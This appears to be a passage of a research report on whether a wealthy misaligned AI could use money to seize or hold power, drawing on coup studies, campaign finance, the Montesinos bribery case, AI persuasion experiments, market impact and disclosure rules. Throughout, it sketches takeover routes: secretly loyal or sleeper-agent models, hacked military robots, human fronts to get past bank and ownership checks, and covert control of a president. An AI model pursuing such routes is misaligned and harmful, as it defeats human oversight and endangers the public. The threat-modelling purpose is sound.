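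Spending on an army can also backfire. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a 2012 article by Jonathan Powell, argues that more resources should make soldiers less willing to overthrow a ruler but better able to do it.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that keeping rival armed forces, which political scientists call counterbalancing, makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. For example, a presidential guard may expect new rulers to disband it, and they can't convincingly promise to keep it. In the 16 attempts she examined, this incentive to resist mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating several forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. An AI that bought one force would still face others whose jobs depended on the coup failing.

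Counterbalancing doesn't seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin found that creating a new rival force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, though she couldn't rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect trouble. A reviewer whose work appears at PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. However, Powell concluded in his dissertation that coup-proofing more broadly does prevent coups, but makes the army less capable.

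An AI might be good at some of these methods. Its copies could read all its supporters' messages and check them against each other, while a human ruler would need a large secret police to do the same. But an AI has no relatives to put in charge of the guard, though its copies might be able to do the guarding themselves.

### Replacing people with AI systems

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a strong reason to doubt that loyalty will remain a barrier. They point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited what rulers can do. AI systems that could do all this work would remove that limit. The report is mainly about people who might seize power, such as heads of state and AI companies. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human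 experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is more than a human-level AI could do.

Institutions may deploy AI systems that obey a single leader, which is called singular loyalty. For example, a president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. Developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, and a threat of war could push the army to deploy them anyway. If the president then ordered a coup, there might be no soldiers in a position to refuse.

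AI systems could also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with AI systems that obey him. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to its successor until one was running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it. According to a 2025 assessment, such deception was still easy to discover, but more advanced AI could make it extremely hard to detect.

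The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and their executives might keep the best systems for themselves. They could use these systems to plan a coup or hack an army's robots. Unlike singular and secret loyalties, exclusive access could be dangerous even if governments and armies had deployed no AI.

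A misaligned AI could exploit similar openings. The paper notes that if people staged a coup with an AI that was hiding its own goals, the AI might later take power from them. If copies of an AI ran an army's robots, the AI wouldn't have to pay those copies or worry that a rival would outbid it, provided they shared its goals. It wouldn't have to buy the robots either. The army might have installed the AI voluntarily, or the AI might have hacked into the robots or tampered with the training of the model that controlled them.

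So an AI could get around the loyalty problem without spending much money, but money alone wouldn't be enough. A rich AI with no access to the army's systems could try to bribe an engineer to install altered software. That might be far cheaper than bribing a battalion, but the plan would still depend on the engineer keeping quiet.

Money would help more if the AI built a robot army of its own. The authors imagine a company that raises trillions of dollars, fills its factories with general-purpose robots and then orders them to make armed drones. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18 an hour, 100,000 robots would cost

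100,000 × $18 × 8,760 hours = $15.8 billion a year,

and at $1 an hour they would cost $876 million. An AI with $100 billion could afford either. But it would need robots that could really replace soldiers, which the ones in Ukraine mostly can't yet, as well as the chips and weapons to equip them.

A coup wouldn't require fully automated armed forces. According to the report, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. As long as those other forces were human, their officers would still have to judge which side would win. In one of the report's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, and officers might find it more convincing because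 they were used to following the adviser's recommendations.

Governments could make a coup harder by acting before military AI systems are in place. The paper recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies get their AI from several independent developers, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. It acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove some of these protections.

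The people whose help an AI would need first could also be replaced later. The paper warns that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even the allies who had helped him take power. A general considering an AI's offer would have to expect the same, so he might demand far more money in advance or refuse.

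## Political influence, office and legitimacy

An AI that couldn't rely on soldiers might work through politics instead. Lobbying and campaigning are legal, and many of the people who do them expect payment, so the AI could hire help without asking anyone to risk execution. Money might buy influence over a particular decision, such as a vote in parliament or a ruling on where companies can build data centres. It might also buy an office, though a human would have to hold it on the AI's behalf. It is much less clear that money can buy legitimacy, which is the belief among the ruled that their ruler has a right to be obeyed. Someone can have one of these without the others. For example, a lobbyist can get a law changed without being able to command anyone, and a president can hold office while most citizens think he stole the election.

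### Influence over decisions

The best evidence comes from the United States, where campaigns have to publish most of their donations. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies gave politicians so little when government decisions were worth so much to them. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that donations were still small compared with what was at stake. Candidates and parties raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million, and the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. If donations reliably bought contracts, companies should have given far more. But 40% of the 500 largest American companies didn't have a political action committee (PAC), a fund that can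 legally give to candidates on a company's behalf.

They concluded that donations rarely change how legislators vote. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of voting in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive. They also analysed the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. In the estimate that showed the largest effect, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. When they compared each member's scores only with the same member's scores in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

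Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give for the same reasons people give to charity. They care about the cause, or a friend asks them. The average donor in 2000 gave about $115, which is very unlikely to buy a favour.

Political influence might be cheap on questions that few voters follow. In 1985, American sugar producers gave $192,000 to members of Congress who were about to vote on the sugar subsidy. The House kept the subsidy by 267 votes to 146, but one economist estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the donations. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years, about 26,000 times what the producers gave. If such bargains were common, other industries would presumably have copied them, so they probably exist only in a few niches. An AI could look for these niches, for example in the rules on permits for backup generators,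 but it would find it much harder to buy a law that millions of people opposed.

Studies of votes also miss what happens before a bill reaches the floor. In a 2014 experiment with the campaign group CREDO Action, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that lawmakers were far more likely to meet donors than ordinary constituents, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. A meeting doesn't guarantee agreement, but it would let a front present the AI's prepared arguments in person.

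### What campaign spending does to elections

The often-repeated claim that the candidate who spends more wins 90% of the time is a poor guide to what money does, since donors like to back winners and most seats are safe. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that candidates in safe House seats spent an average of about $500,000 combined, compared with over $2.5 million in the closest races. The bigger spender in a safe seat would usually have won with much less.

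Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, dealt with this problem by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. In simplified form, suppose a candidate's share of the vote is

V = q + bS + e,

where q is everything lasting about the candidates and the district, S is the candidate's spending, b is the effect of each dollar and e is luck. Subtracting the first contest from the second gives

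V₂ − V₁ = b(S₂ − S₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

Levitt controlled for the candidates' popularity, so that a candidate's natural strength wasn't mistaken for the effect of spending. He found that campaign money had an extremely small effect, regardless of which candidate spent it. His estimates for challengers were about a tenth of those in earlier studies.

The method doesn't remove all bias. A challenger whose chances have improved since the last election may find it easier to raise money, which would make spending look more effective than it is. An incumbent in trouble may also raise more, which would make spending look less effective than it is.

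Field experiments avoid both problems because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. By the time of a general election, most voters have a party they usually support and have already heard a lot from both sides.

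The average effect was zero, but careful campaigns sometimes did better. Working America, a group linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to find which voters would respond. Kalla and Broockman reported that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. An AI with thousands of copies could run many more such experiments than a human campaign. It might also be more persuasive in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party.

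All this research concerns ordinary amounts of money. The 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion, so an AI with $100 billion could spend six times as much as every candidate, party and outside group combined. Nobody has tried that, and small effects per dollar could add up. But an advertisement would probably do little more to persuade television viewers who had already seen it thirty times, and some would start to resent whoever was paying for it.

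### Rich campaigns that lost and won

Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative judge Brad Schimel in the April 2025 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Musk also handed out $1 million cheques to voters. Schimel lost to Susan Crawford by about ten points, in a state that Donald Trump had narrowly won five months earlier.

The companies that build and use data centres are among the richest in the world, but on 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local measures on data centres that CNBC counted across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results suggest that a hidden owner who wanted a data centre could have trouble getting local people to accept it, though they don't show how much the industry spent in each town.

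The app companies did much better in California in 2020. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. Their opponents, mainly trade unions, had roughly a tenth as much. The measure passed with almost 59% of the vote.

Cryptocurrency companies' political spending also seemed to work. Fairshake and its allied committees, which the companies funded, spent more than $130 million on congressional races in 2024, including about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost, and most of the candidates the committees supported won. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

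No single case can show what would have happened without the money. Musk's opponents also spent tens of millions of dollars, and his involvement may have brought out voters who disliked him. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by 11 points, so he might have lost anyway. Fairshake backed many candidates who were already likely to win, which made its record look more impressive. Proposition 22 might have passed with half the spending.

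Fairshake could have gained influence even if it changed few votes. A senator who believes that crypto money ended Brown's career has a reason not to annoy the industry, whether or not the belief is correct. An AI might get a similar effect from one conspicuous victory, but it would have to let politicians know that someone was willing to spend the money again.

Rivals can respond with their own money. Leading the Future, a group of committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. An AI that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms would therefore have been one of several rich participants, and the others could have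 spent more as soon as they saw its advertisements.

### How Vladimiro Montesinos bought Peru's institutions

Bribery can achieve much more than campaign spending, at least for someone who already has power. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's intelligence service, largely ran the country in the name of its elected president, Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and the owners of television channels, kept receipts, and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much he paid to bribe each institution between 1998 and 2000.

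| Who took the bribes | Usual payment each month | Estimated total each month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Three largest private television channels | about $500,000–1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

The totals add up to roughly $3.55 million a month, or $43 million a year. At that rate, $100 billion would last more than 2,300 years, though the figure for judges is partly a guess and the table leaves out favours and government advertising.

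The bribes bought influence over Congress, the elections board and television. Fujimori's party won only 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority, so Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to join it and five more to stay in the opposition as informants. Judges on the elections board had already let Fujimori stand for a third term despite the constitution. When an opposition candidate held a press conference, Montesinos boasted that no television channel had shown it and that it "never existed".

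McMillan and Zoido offer two explanations for why bribing television cost Montesinos over ten times as much as bribing Congress. He needed only some of the politicians, so he could leave out anyone who asked for too much, but a single popular channel could expose him even if he had bribed all the others. Television also creates common knowledge, as a radio announcement can in a coup. A citizen who knows that millions of others have seen the same evidence of corruption has more reason to join a protest. The owners' wealth probably mattered too, since a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them.

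Montesinos also found ways around the lack of enforceable contracts. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who betrayed him would lose future income. The videos discouraged betrayal because they could ruin both sides. They even protected him from Fujimori, who couldn't safely dismiss a man with such evidence against the government.

One of those videos brought him down. On 14 September 2000, the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change parties. Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, showed it repeatedly. Montesinos had never bribed Channel N, perhaps because he thought it too small to matter, or because its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, cared too much about its reputation to take a bribe. He ordered the large channels to play the story down, but they began showing the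 tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. About 1,600 people later faced criminal charges.

Montesinos had a great deal of power that his money hadn't bought, so his case doesn't show that an AI could buy control of a country for $43 million a year. He tapped telephones, influenced which judge heard a case and controlled promotions in the army, where his appointees held all 17 of the top posts by 2000. The government could also punish people who refused him, a threat that a rich outsider couldn't make. Baruch Ivcher, who owned the second-largest television channel, said he had turned down $19 million. After his channel broadcast reports about Montesinos, officials took away his Peruvian citizenship, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders.

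The Peruvian case, like selectorate theory, suggests that money helps more with keeping power than with getting it. But we know about the bribes only because the scheme failed. Economists would have no receipts to study from a similar scheme that never leaked, so the case doesn't show how often such schemes succeed.

An AI's copies could watch every broadcast and track every promise, but the AI would face far more outlets than Montesinos did. Anyone with a phone can now publish a video, and the AI would need to control the main social media companies or flood their platforms with false stories to stop people from seeing it.

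### Influence through persuasion

An AI that could change people's minds by talking to them might not need to bribe them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with one of the best models moved opinion about 10 points more than no persuasive conversation.

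Using a bigger model helped only a little. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of the further training OpenAI had given them. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. An AI with very little money could therefore be about as persuasive as a much richer one.

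Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Its advantage seemed to come from making more factual claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

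But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI also raised much more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but neither detectably affected a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. An AI seeking political support would have to keep talking to people or reach them just before they voted.

Changing someone's answer on an opinion scale is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures.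 It may therefore be easier for an AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents. Signing a petition is also easy, and someone who signs one against nuclear weapons after a short chat may not be willing to face riot police.

Outside an experiment, the main difficulty in persuading voters with a chatbot is getting them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. They thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale. They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are now old models. Better models might lower the cost per voter, but busy people could ignore them just as easily.

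An AI could pay people to talk to it, as researchers pay participants in these experiments. Offering ten million people $5 each would cost $50 million, less than half of what Fairshake spent in 2024. The participants would probably wonder who was paying, though, and journalists certainly would. An AI that already ran a popular chatbot wouldn't have to pay, because its users would start the conversations themselves.

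### Why ruling without legitimacy costs more

Persuading people about housing or immigration is very different from persuading them that an AI should rule. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* that people obey rulers out of habit, fear and self-interest, but these are too unreliable on their own, so every ruler also tries to make people believe in his right to rule. Weber wrote that this belief can rest on long tradition, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or laws that people accept as properly made. Legitimacy in his sense depends on what people believe, so a terrible ruler can be legitimate if enough people accept him.

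In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler describes interviewing 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than their fear of getting caught. People were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate if they thought the police and courts treated people fairly. The study relied on people's own reports about everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, so it is weaker evidence of how people would behave under a dictator.

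In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people pay taxes because they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and think others are paying too, though they also know it can punish them if they don't. She later worked with Audrey Sacks and Tyler to separate the belief that one ought to obey from obedience itself, which may come only from fear.

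A simple calculation shows why the difference matters to a ruler's budget. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, a share v of them obey willingly, and it costs $2,000 a year to pay or police each of the rest. The ruler must then spend

50 million × (1 − v) × $2,000.

Suppose an AI controls a country of 50 million people and must spend $2,000 a year to coerce each person who doesn't obey willingly. If 95% obey willingly, coercing the rest costs $5 billion a year. If only half do, it costs $50 billion, and an AI with $100 billion and no other income would run out of money in two years. The $2,000 is an invented figure, and the real cost per person would probably rise as more people resisted. Police can arrest one person who refuses to pay taxes, but if a million refuse at once, each is fairly safe.

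### Seizing power and keeping it

Legitimacy isn't necessary for seizing power, since officers in a coup tend to back whoever they expect to win. Rulers can also survive for a long time without it. Many people in Eastern Europe thought Moscow had imposed their communist governments on them, but the threat of Soviet force kept those governments in power for about forty years. They collapsed within months in 1989, after it became clear that Soviet troops would no longer save them.

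An AI might also rule through people who were already legitimate. Montesinos never won an election, but he exercised power through Fujimori, an elected president whom many Peruvians admired because inflation had fallen from over 7,000% to about 10% and the police had captured the leader of the Shining Path, a violent Maoist group. An AI that secretly controlled a popular president could issue orders through ministries that people were used to obeying, without having to convince anyone of its own right to rule. Its power would depend on keeping the secret and on the president's continued cooperation, and he could decide at any time that he no longer needed the AI.

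Rulers with oil have tried paying people not to resist. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because their governments could keep taxes low and spend generously. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Shared among about 28 million residents, that was

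$130 billion ÷ 28 million = $4,600 each.

The monarchy survived, but it also had loyal security forces and senior clerics who declared protests to be against Islam. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, also had plenty of oil money, but he lost power that year to rebels backed by NATO aircraft.

The Saudi programme alone would have cost more than an AI's entire $100 billion, in a country with less than 0.5% of the world's people. The king could afford it because oil would bring in more money the next year. An AI trying to buy acquiescence would also need a large, continuing income, and people might stop cooperating as soon as it missed a payment.

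Automated factories and AI workers might eventually provide that income and make the AI less dependent on its subjects' cooperation, though it would still have to stop its subjects from cutting its power lines.

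## Large purchases, rising prices and official scrutiny

An AI that paid a whole population to cooperate, or rented as many chips as a leading developer, would buy enough to raise prices and attract attention. With more money it could pay the higher prices, but spending more would do little to satisfy investigators and might prompt an investigation sooner.

### What a large buyer does to the price of goods

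A buyer's price impact is the change in price that its own purchases cause. For goods such as copper or memory chips, the impact depends on how readily producers and other buyers adjust. When the price rises by 1%, the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers increase output, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which other buyers cut back.

Suppose an AI wants to buy an extra quantity equal to a share s of the market. The price has to rise until new output and other buyers' cutbacks together free up that much, so

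price rise ≈ s ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If s is 10%, the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the rise is

0.10 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167, or about 17%.

Production would rise by only 1.7% in this example, while other buyers would give up 8.3%. Most of what the AI gained would therefore come from existing users of the good, who might complain to their governments.

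Waiting makes large purchases cheaper. If producers had time to build new factories and the supply elasticity rose to 1, the same purchase would raise the price by less than 7%. Buying a larger share of the market raises the price more, and the formula understates this rise because it is accurate only for small changes. For half the market, the formula gives a rise of 83%, but if both elasticities stayed constant, the actual rise would be about 170%.

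Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to reach $1 trillion in 2026, so an extra $100 billion would have added about 10% to demand. Nobody knows the right elasticities for that market, but a 17% price rise would hardly have stopped a rich buyer. Chip rental prices rose by more than that during the year, and the biggest customers kept renting. The formula also assumes that sellers accept the highest bid, but makers of chips and missiles often don't sell to the highest bidder.

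### What a large order does to the price of shares

An AI might also buy shares, either as an investment or to take control of a company. A share's price depends mostly on what people think the company is worth, and a large order can change their minds.

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), the economist Albert Kyle imagined a market with an insider who knows what a share is really worth, other traders who buy and sell at random, and a dealer who sees only the total of their orders. A surplus of buy orders might mean that the insider has good news, so the dealer raises the price in proportion to the surplus. In the simplest version of the model,

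price change = λ × net orders, where λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ).

Here σᵥ measures the dealer's uncertainty about the share's value, and σᵤ measures how much the random orders vary. If σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1 million shares, λ is $5 per million shares, so an order for 200,000 shares raises the price by $1. Because the dealer can't tell why anyone is buying, an AI that had no inside information and only wanted control of the company would raise the price as much as an insider buying the same number of shares.

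In Kyle's model, an order twice as large has twice the impact. In real markets the impact of large orders grows more slowly, and traders use a rule called the square-root law:

price change ≈ σ × √(Q ÷ V).

Q is the size of the order, V is the volume that normally trades in a day, and σ is the share's daily volatility, or how much its price typically moves in a day. If volatility is 2%, buying a tenth of a day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. Buying ten days' volume, which is a hundred times as much, moves the price by 2% × √10, or about 6%, which is only ten times as far.

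Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law that an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. They used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Investors usually split a large order into many small ones, so the researchers treated consecutive orders in the same direction from one account as a single purchase or sale. They measured the exponent, which is 0.5 if the law is exact, for 2,299 sets of data on frequently traded shares. The average was 0.489, and the results varied by about as much as they would by chance if the true exponent were 0.5 for every share. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493.

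They also estimated a multiplier for the right-hand side of the formula, which averaged 0.84 across shares. That would reduce the impact in the two examples to about 0.5% and 5%. For very small orders, they expect the impact to be proportional to the order's size, as in Kyle's model.

A follow-up study of Tokyo data, *The "double" square-root law* (2025), suggests that the law comes largely from the mechanics of trading. Each small order within a large purchase moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its own size, and the effect then fades. If so, an AI's purchases would raise the price even if other traders learned nothing from its orders.

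The law can give a rough idea of what it costs to take over a company. If 0.5% of a company's shares trade each day, half of them amount to 100 days' volume, and buying them would raise the price by

2% × √100 = 20%.

This applies the law far outside ordinary trading, but the answer is plausible because buyers who take over listed companies often pay 20 to 40% more than the market price. A premium of that size would make purchases more expensive for a rich AI but wouldn't limit how much it could buy.

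### How the Hunt brothers bought silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce. According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the brothers and a company they shared with two Saudi investors controlled about 123 million ounces at the end of July 1979 and 195 million, around 15% of the world's estimated stocks, five months later.

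About half of this was in futures contracts, which are agreements to buy at a set price on a later date. Traders put down only a deposit, called margin. At the end of 1979, $30,000 was enough for a contract on 5,000 ounces of silver worth more than $170,000. Traders settle their gains and losses in cash every day, so by January the Hunts and their company were receiving about $97 million for each $1 rise in the price of silver.

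According to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), two groups of traders, one of them the Hunts, owned more than half of the silver available for delivery in warehouses licensed by COMEX, a New York metals exchange. Their contracts for March 1980 came to 122% of all the silver in those warehouses, so there wouldn't have been enough if both groups had demanded delivery.

| Date | Silver price per ounce | Events |
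|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | about $9 | The Hunts and their company control 123 million ounces |
| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 | They control 195 million ounces |
| 7 January 1980 | not given | COMEX limits how many contracts a trader may hold |
| 17 January | over $50 | The price peaks |
| 21 January | about $44 | COMEX bans most new purchases of silver futures |
| 22 January | $34 | The price falls by about $10 in a day |
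| Late January to 7 March | $31–38.50 | The Hunts borrow heavily |
| 27 March | $10.80 | Brokers sell off the Hunts' contracts |

At the peak, the Hunts' silver was worth $9.8 billion on paper. The SEC staff pointed out that such figures assume the owner could sell the whole amount near the quoted price, which was very doubtful. At $10.80 an ounce, 195 million ounces would have been worth $2.1 billion.

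The market also became much harder to trade in as the Hunts' share of it grew. The average daily price swing rose from about 1.2% in August 1979 to 9% in January 1980, while trading volume fell substantially. By the square-root law, the rise in volatility alone would have multiplied an order's impact on the price by seven or eight.

### Whether price or the exchanges stopped the Hunts

High prices worked against the Hunts by drawing out silver that nobody had been offering for sale. The Silver Institute, an industry association, describes people selling old coins, jewellery and sterling tableware for their metal. Manufacturers introduced silver-saving methods that had been too expensive when silver cost $5 an ounce but made sense at $15. To keep the price at $50, the Hunts or somebody else would have had to buy all this extra silver, month after month.

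The exchanges could act much faster. Chicago's futures exchange had set limits in October 1979, and in January COMEX limited each trader to 2,000 contracts. The Hunts and their company held about 20,000 across the two exchanges. Two weeks later, COMEX banned new positions except for traders protecting an existing business in silver, so other traders could only close the positions they already had. The price fell by almost a quarter the next day.

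The timing suggests the rules ended the rise, although the price had peaked four days before the ban. The Hunts were only one cause of the rise. The Silver Institute lists high inflation, the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the reasons investors wanted silver.

The rules explain less about the second collapse. For six weeks after the ban, silver cost more than three times what it had the previous summer. The Hunts could still have come out ahead if they had been able to wait, but they were short of cash. As prices fell, they had to pay their brokers every day, and they had also agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces from one dealer for about $1 billion. Their loans against silver grew from $522 million on 17 January to $1.4 billion on 27 March, while more and more banks turned them down. Barclays refused partly because selling the Hunts' collateral could have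 pushed the price of silver too low to repay the loan.

So the exchanges probably did more to stop the Hunts from buying, high prices made a fall likely, and debt made the fall disastrous for them. The brothers stopped paying their brokers on 25 and 26 March and needed a $1.1 billion bank loan, arranged through a family oil company, to settle their debts. Both later went bankrupt. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Bunker Hunt settled charges that year with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, without admitting or denying them.

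An AI that paid in cash would avoid the Hunts' worst mistake. Nobody could have forced the brothers to sell silver they owned outright, though they would still have had a large loss on paper. But the AI would still have to obey the exchange's rules. COMEX justified its limits by saying that the Hunts and a few others were using the futures market to acquire silver and that positions it had previously accepted were now too big.

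The Hunts complained that some of the governors who changed the exchange's rules, or the firms they worked for, had bet against silver and were losing money as its price rose. The CFTC found no evidence that would prove a conflict of interest. Even so, anyone who corners a market takes money from other traders, some of whom may be able to change the market's rules.

### What large buyers have to disclose

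The Hunts traded through about 20 brokerage firms, and the SEC staff found that the main ones had not insisted on knowing how much silver the family held elsewhere or how much it owed. The family had also bought about 7% of Bache, one of its brokers, whose chairman welcomed the Hunts because they could help him fend off a takeover, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009). Officials can notice a large buyer well before anyone acts. CFTC staff wrote a worried report about the Hunts' share of the silver supply in October 1979, three months before COMEX set its limits.

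Today a bank must verify a customer's identity before opening an account (the "know your customer" process). An AI has no legal standing to open one, so the bank would check the person or company acting as its front. For most companies, an American bank must ask for the names of anyone who owns 25% or more and of one person who runs the business. It then monitors the account and files a suspicious-activity report with the government if a payment makes no sense for that customer. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

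Other rules apply to buying companies. Ownership registers record the people who ultimately own or control a company, so that police don't have to trace them through a chain of other companies. Stock market rules require anyone who builds up a large stake in a listed company to disclose it publicly. Competition authorities get advance notice of big mergers, and governments review takeovers that might threaten national security.

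| Rule | When it applies | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| US suspicious-activity reports by banks | Generally $5,000 or more | In October 2025 regulators said that banks need not record why they decided against filing a report |
| US ownership register | Foreign companies registered to do business in the US | In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US |
| UK ownership register | Anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes | In November 2025 identity checks became compulsory for new directors and owners |
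| US disclosure of shareholdings | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | In 2024 the deadline for active investors fell from ten days to five working days |
| US merger notification | Generally $133.9 million or more in 2026 | The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025 |
| UK national security review | More than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors | The law took effect in 2022 |

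In the United States, a committee of government departments can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, and the president can block it. There is no single ownership threshold for review. The parties must notify the committee of some deals involving sensitive technology. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries and tighter restrictions on Chinese investors. The British law covers British buyers as well as foreign ones.

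The largest of these changes weakened the American ownership register, which Congress created in 2021 to cover more than 30 million companies. Almost all of them are now exempt. Banks still have to ask their corporate customers who owns them, but police can no longer expect to find that information in a central database.

Someone planning to take over a large American company would generally have to notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days before owning more than $133.9 million of its stock, which is only 1.3% of a company worth $10 billion. At 5%, the buyer would also have to state publicly where the money came from and what the stake was for. Other shareholders could then demand a higher price, so disclosure adds to price impact.

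None of this stops an honest buyer, and companies are sold every day. A front would face more risk, because its owners would have to explain a fortune that wasn't theirs. Lying on these forms is a crime, so each purchase would give the people who signed them another reason to fear prosecution.

Much of what an AI would want to buy falls outside the rules on shares and mergers. A company can rent chips or hire programmers without notifying a competition authority, however much it spends. Banks would still check the payments, but a company that rents servers and pays its bills looks much like thousands of others.

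### How much illicit money the authorities catch

Most criminals keep their money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that European authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. These figures are old, and they are imprecise because criminals don't report their earnings. But the true rates would have to be at least ten times higher before most criminals had much reason to fear losing their money.

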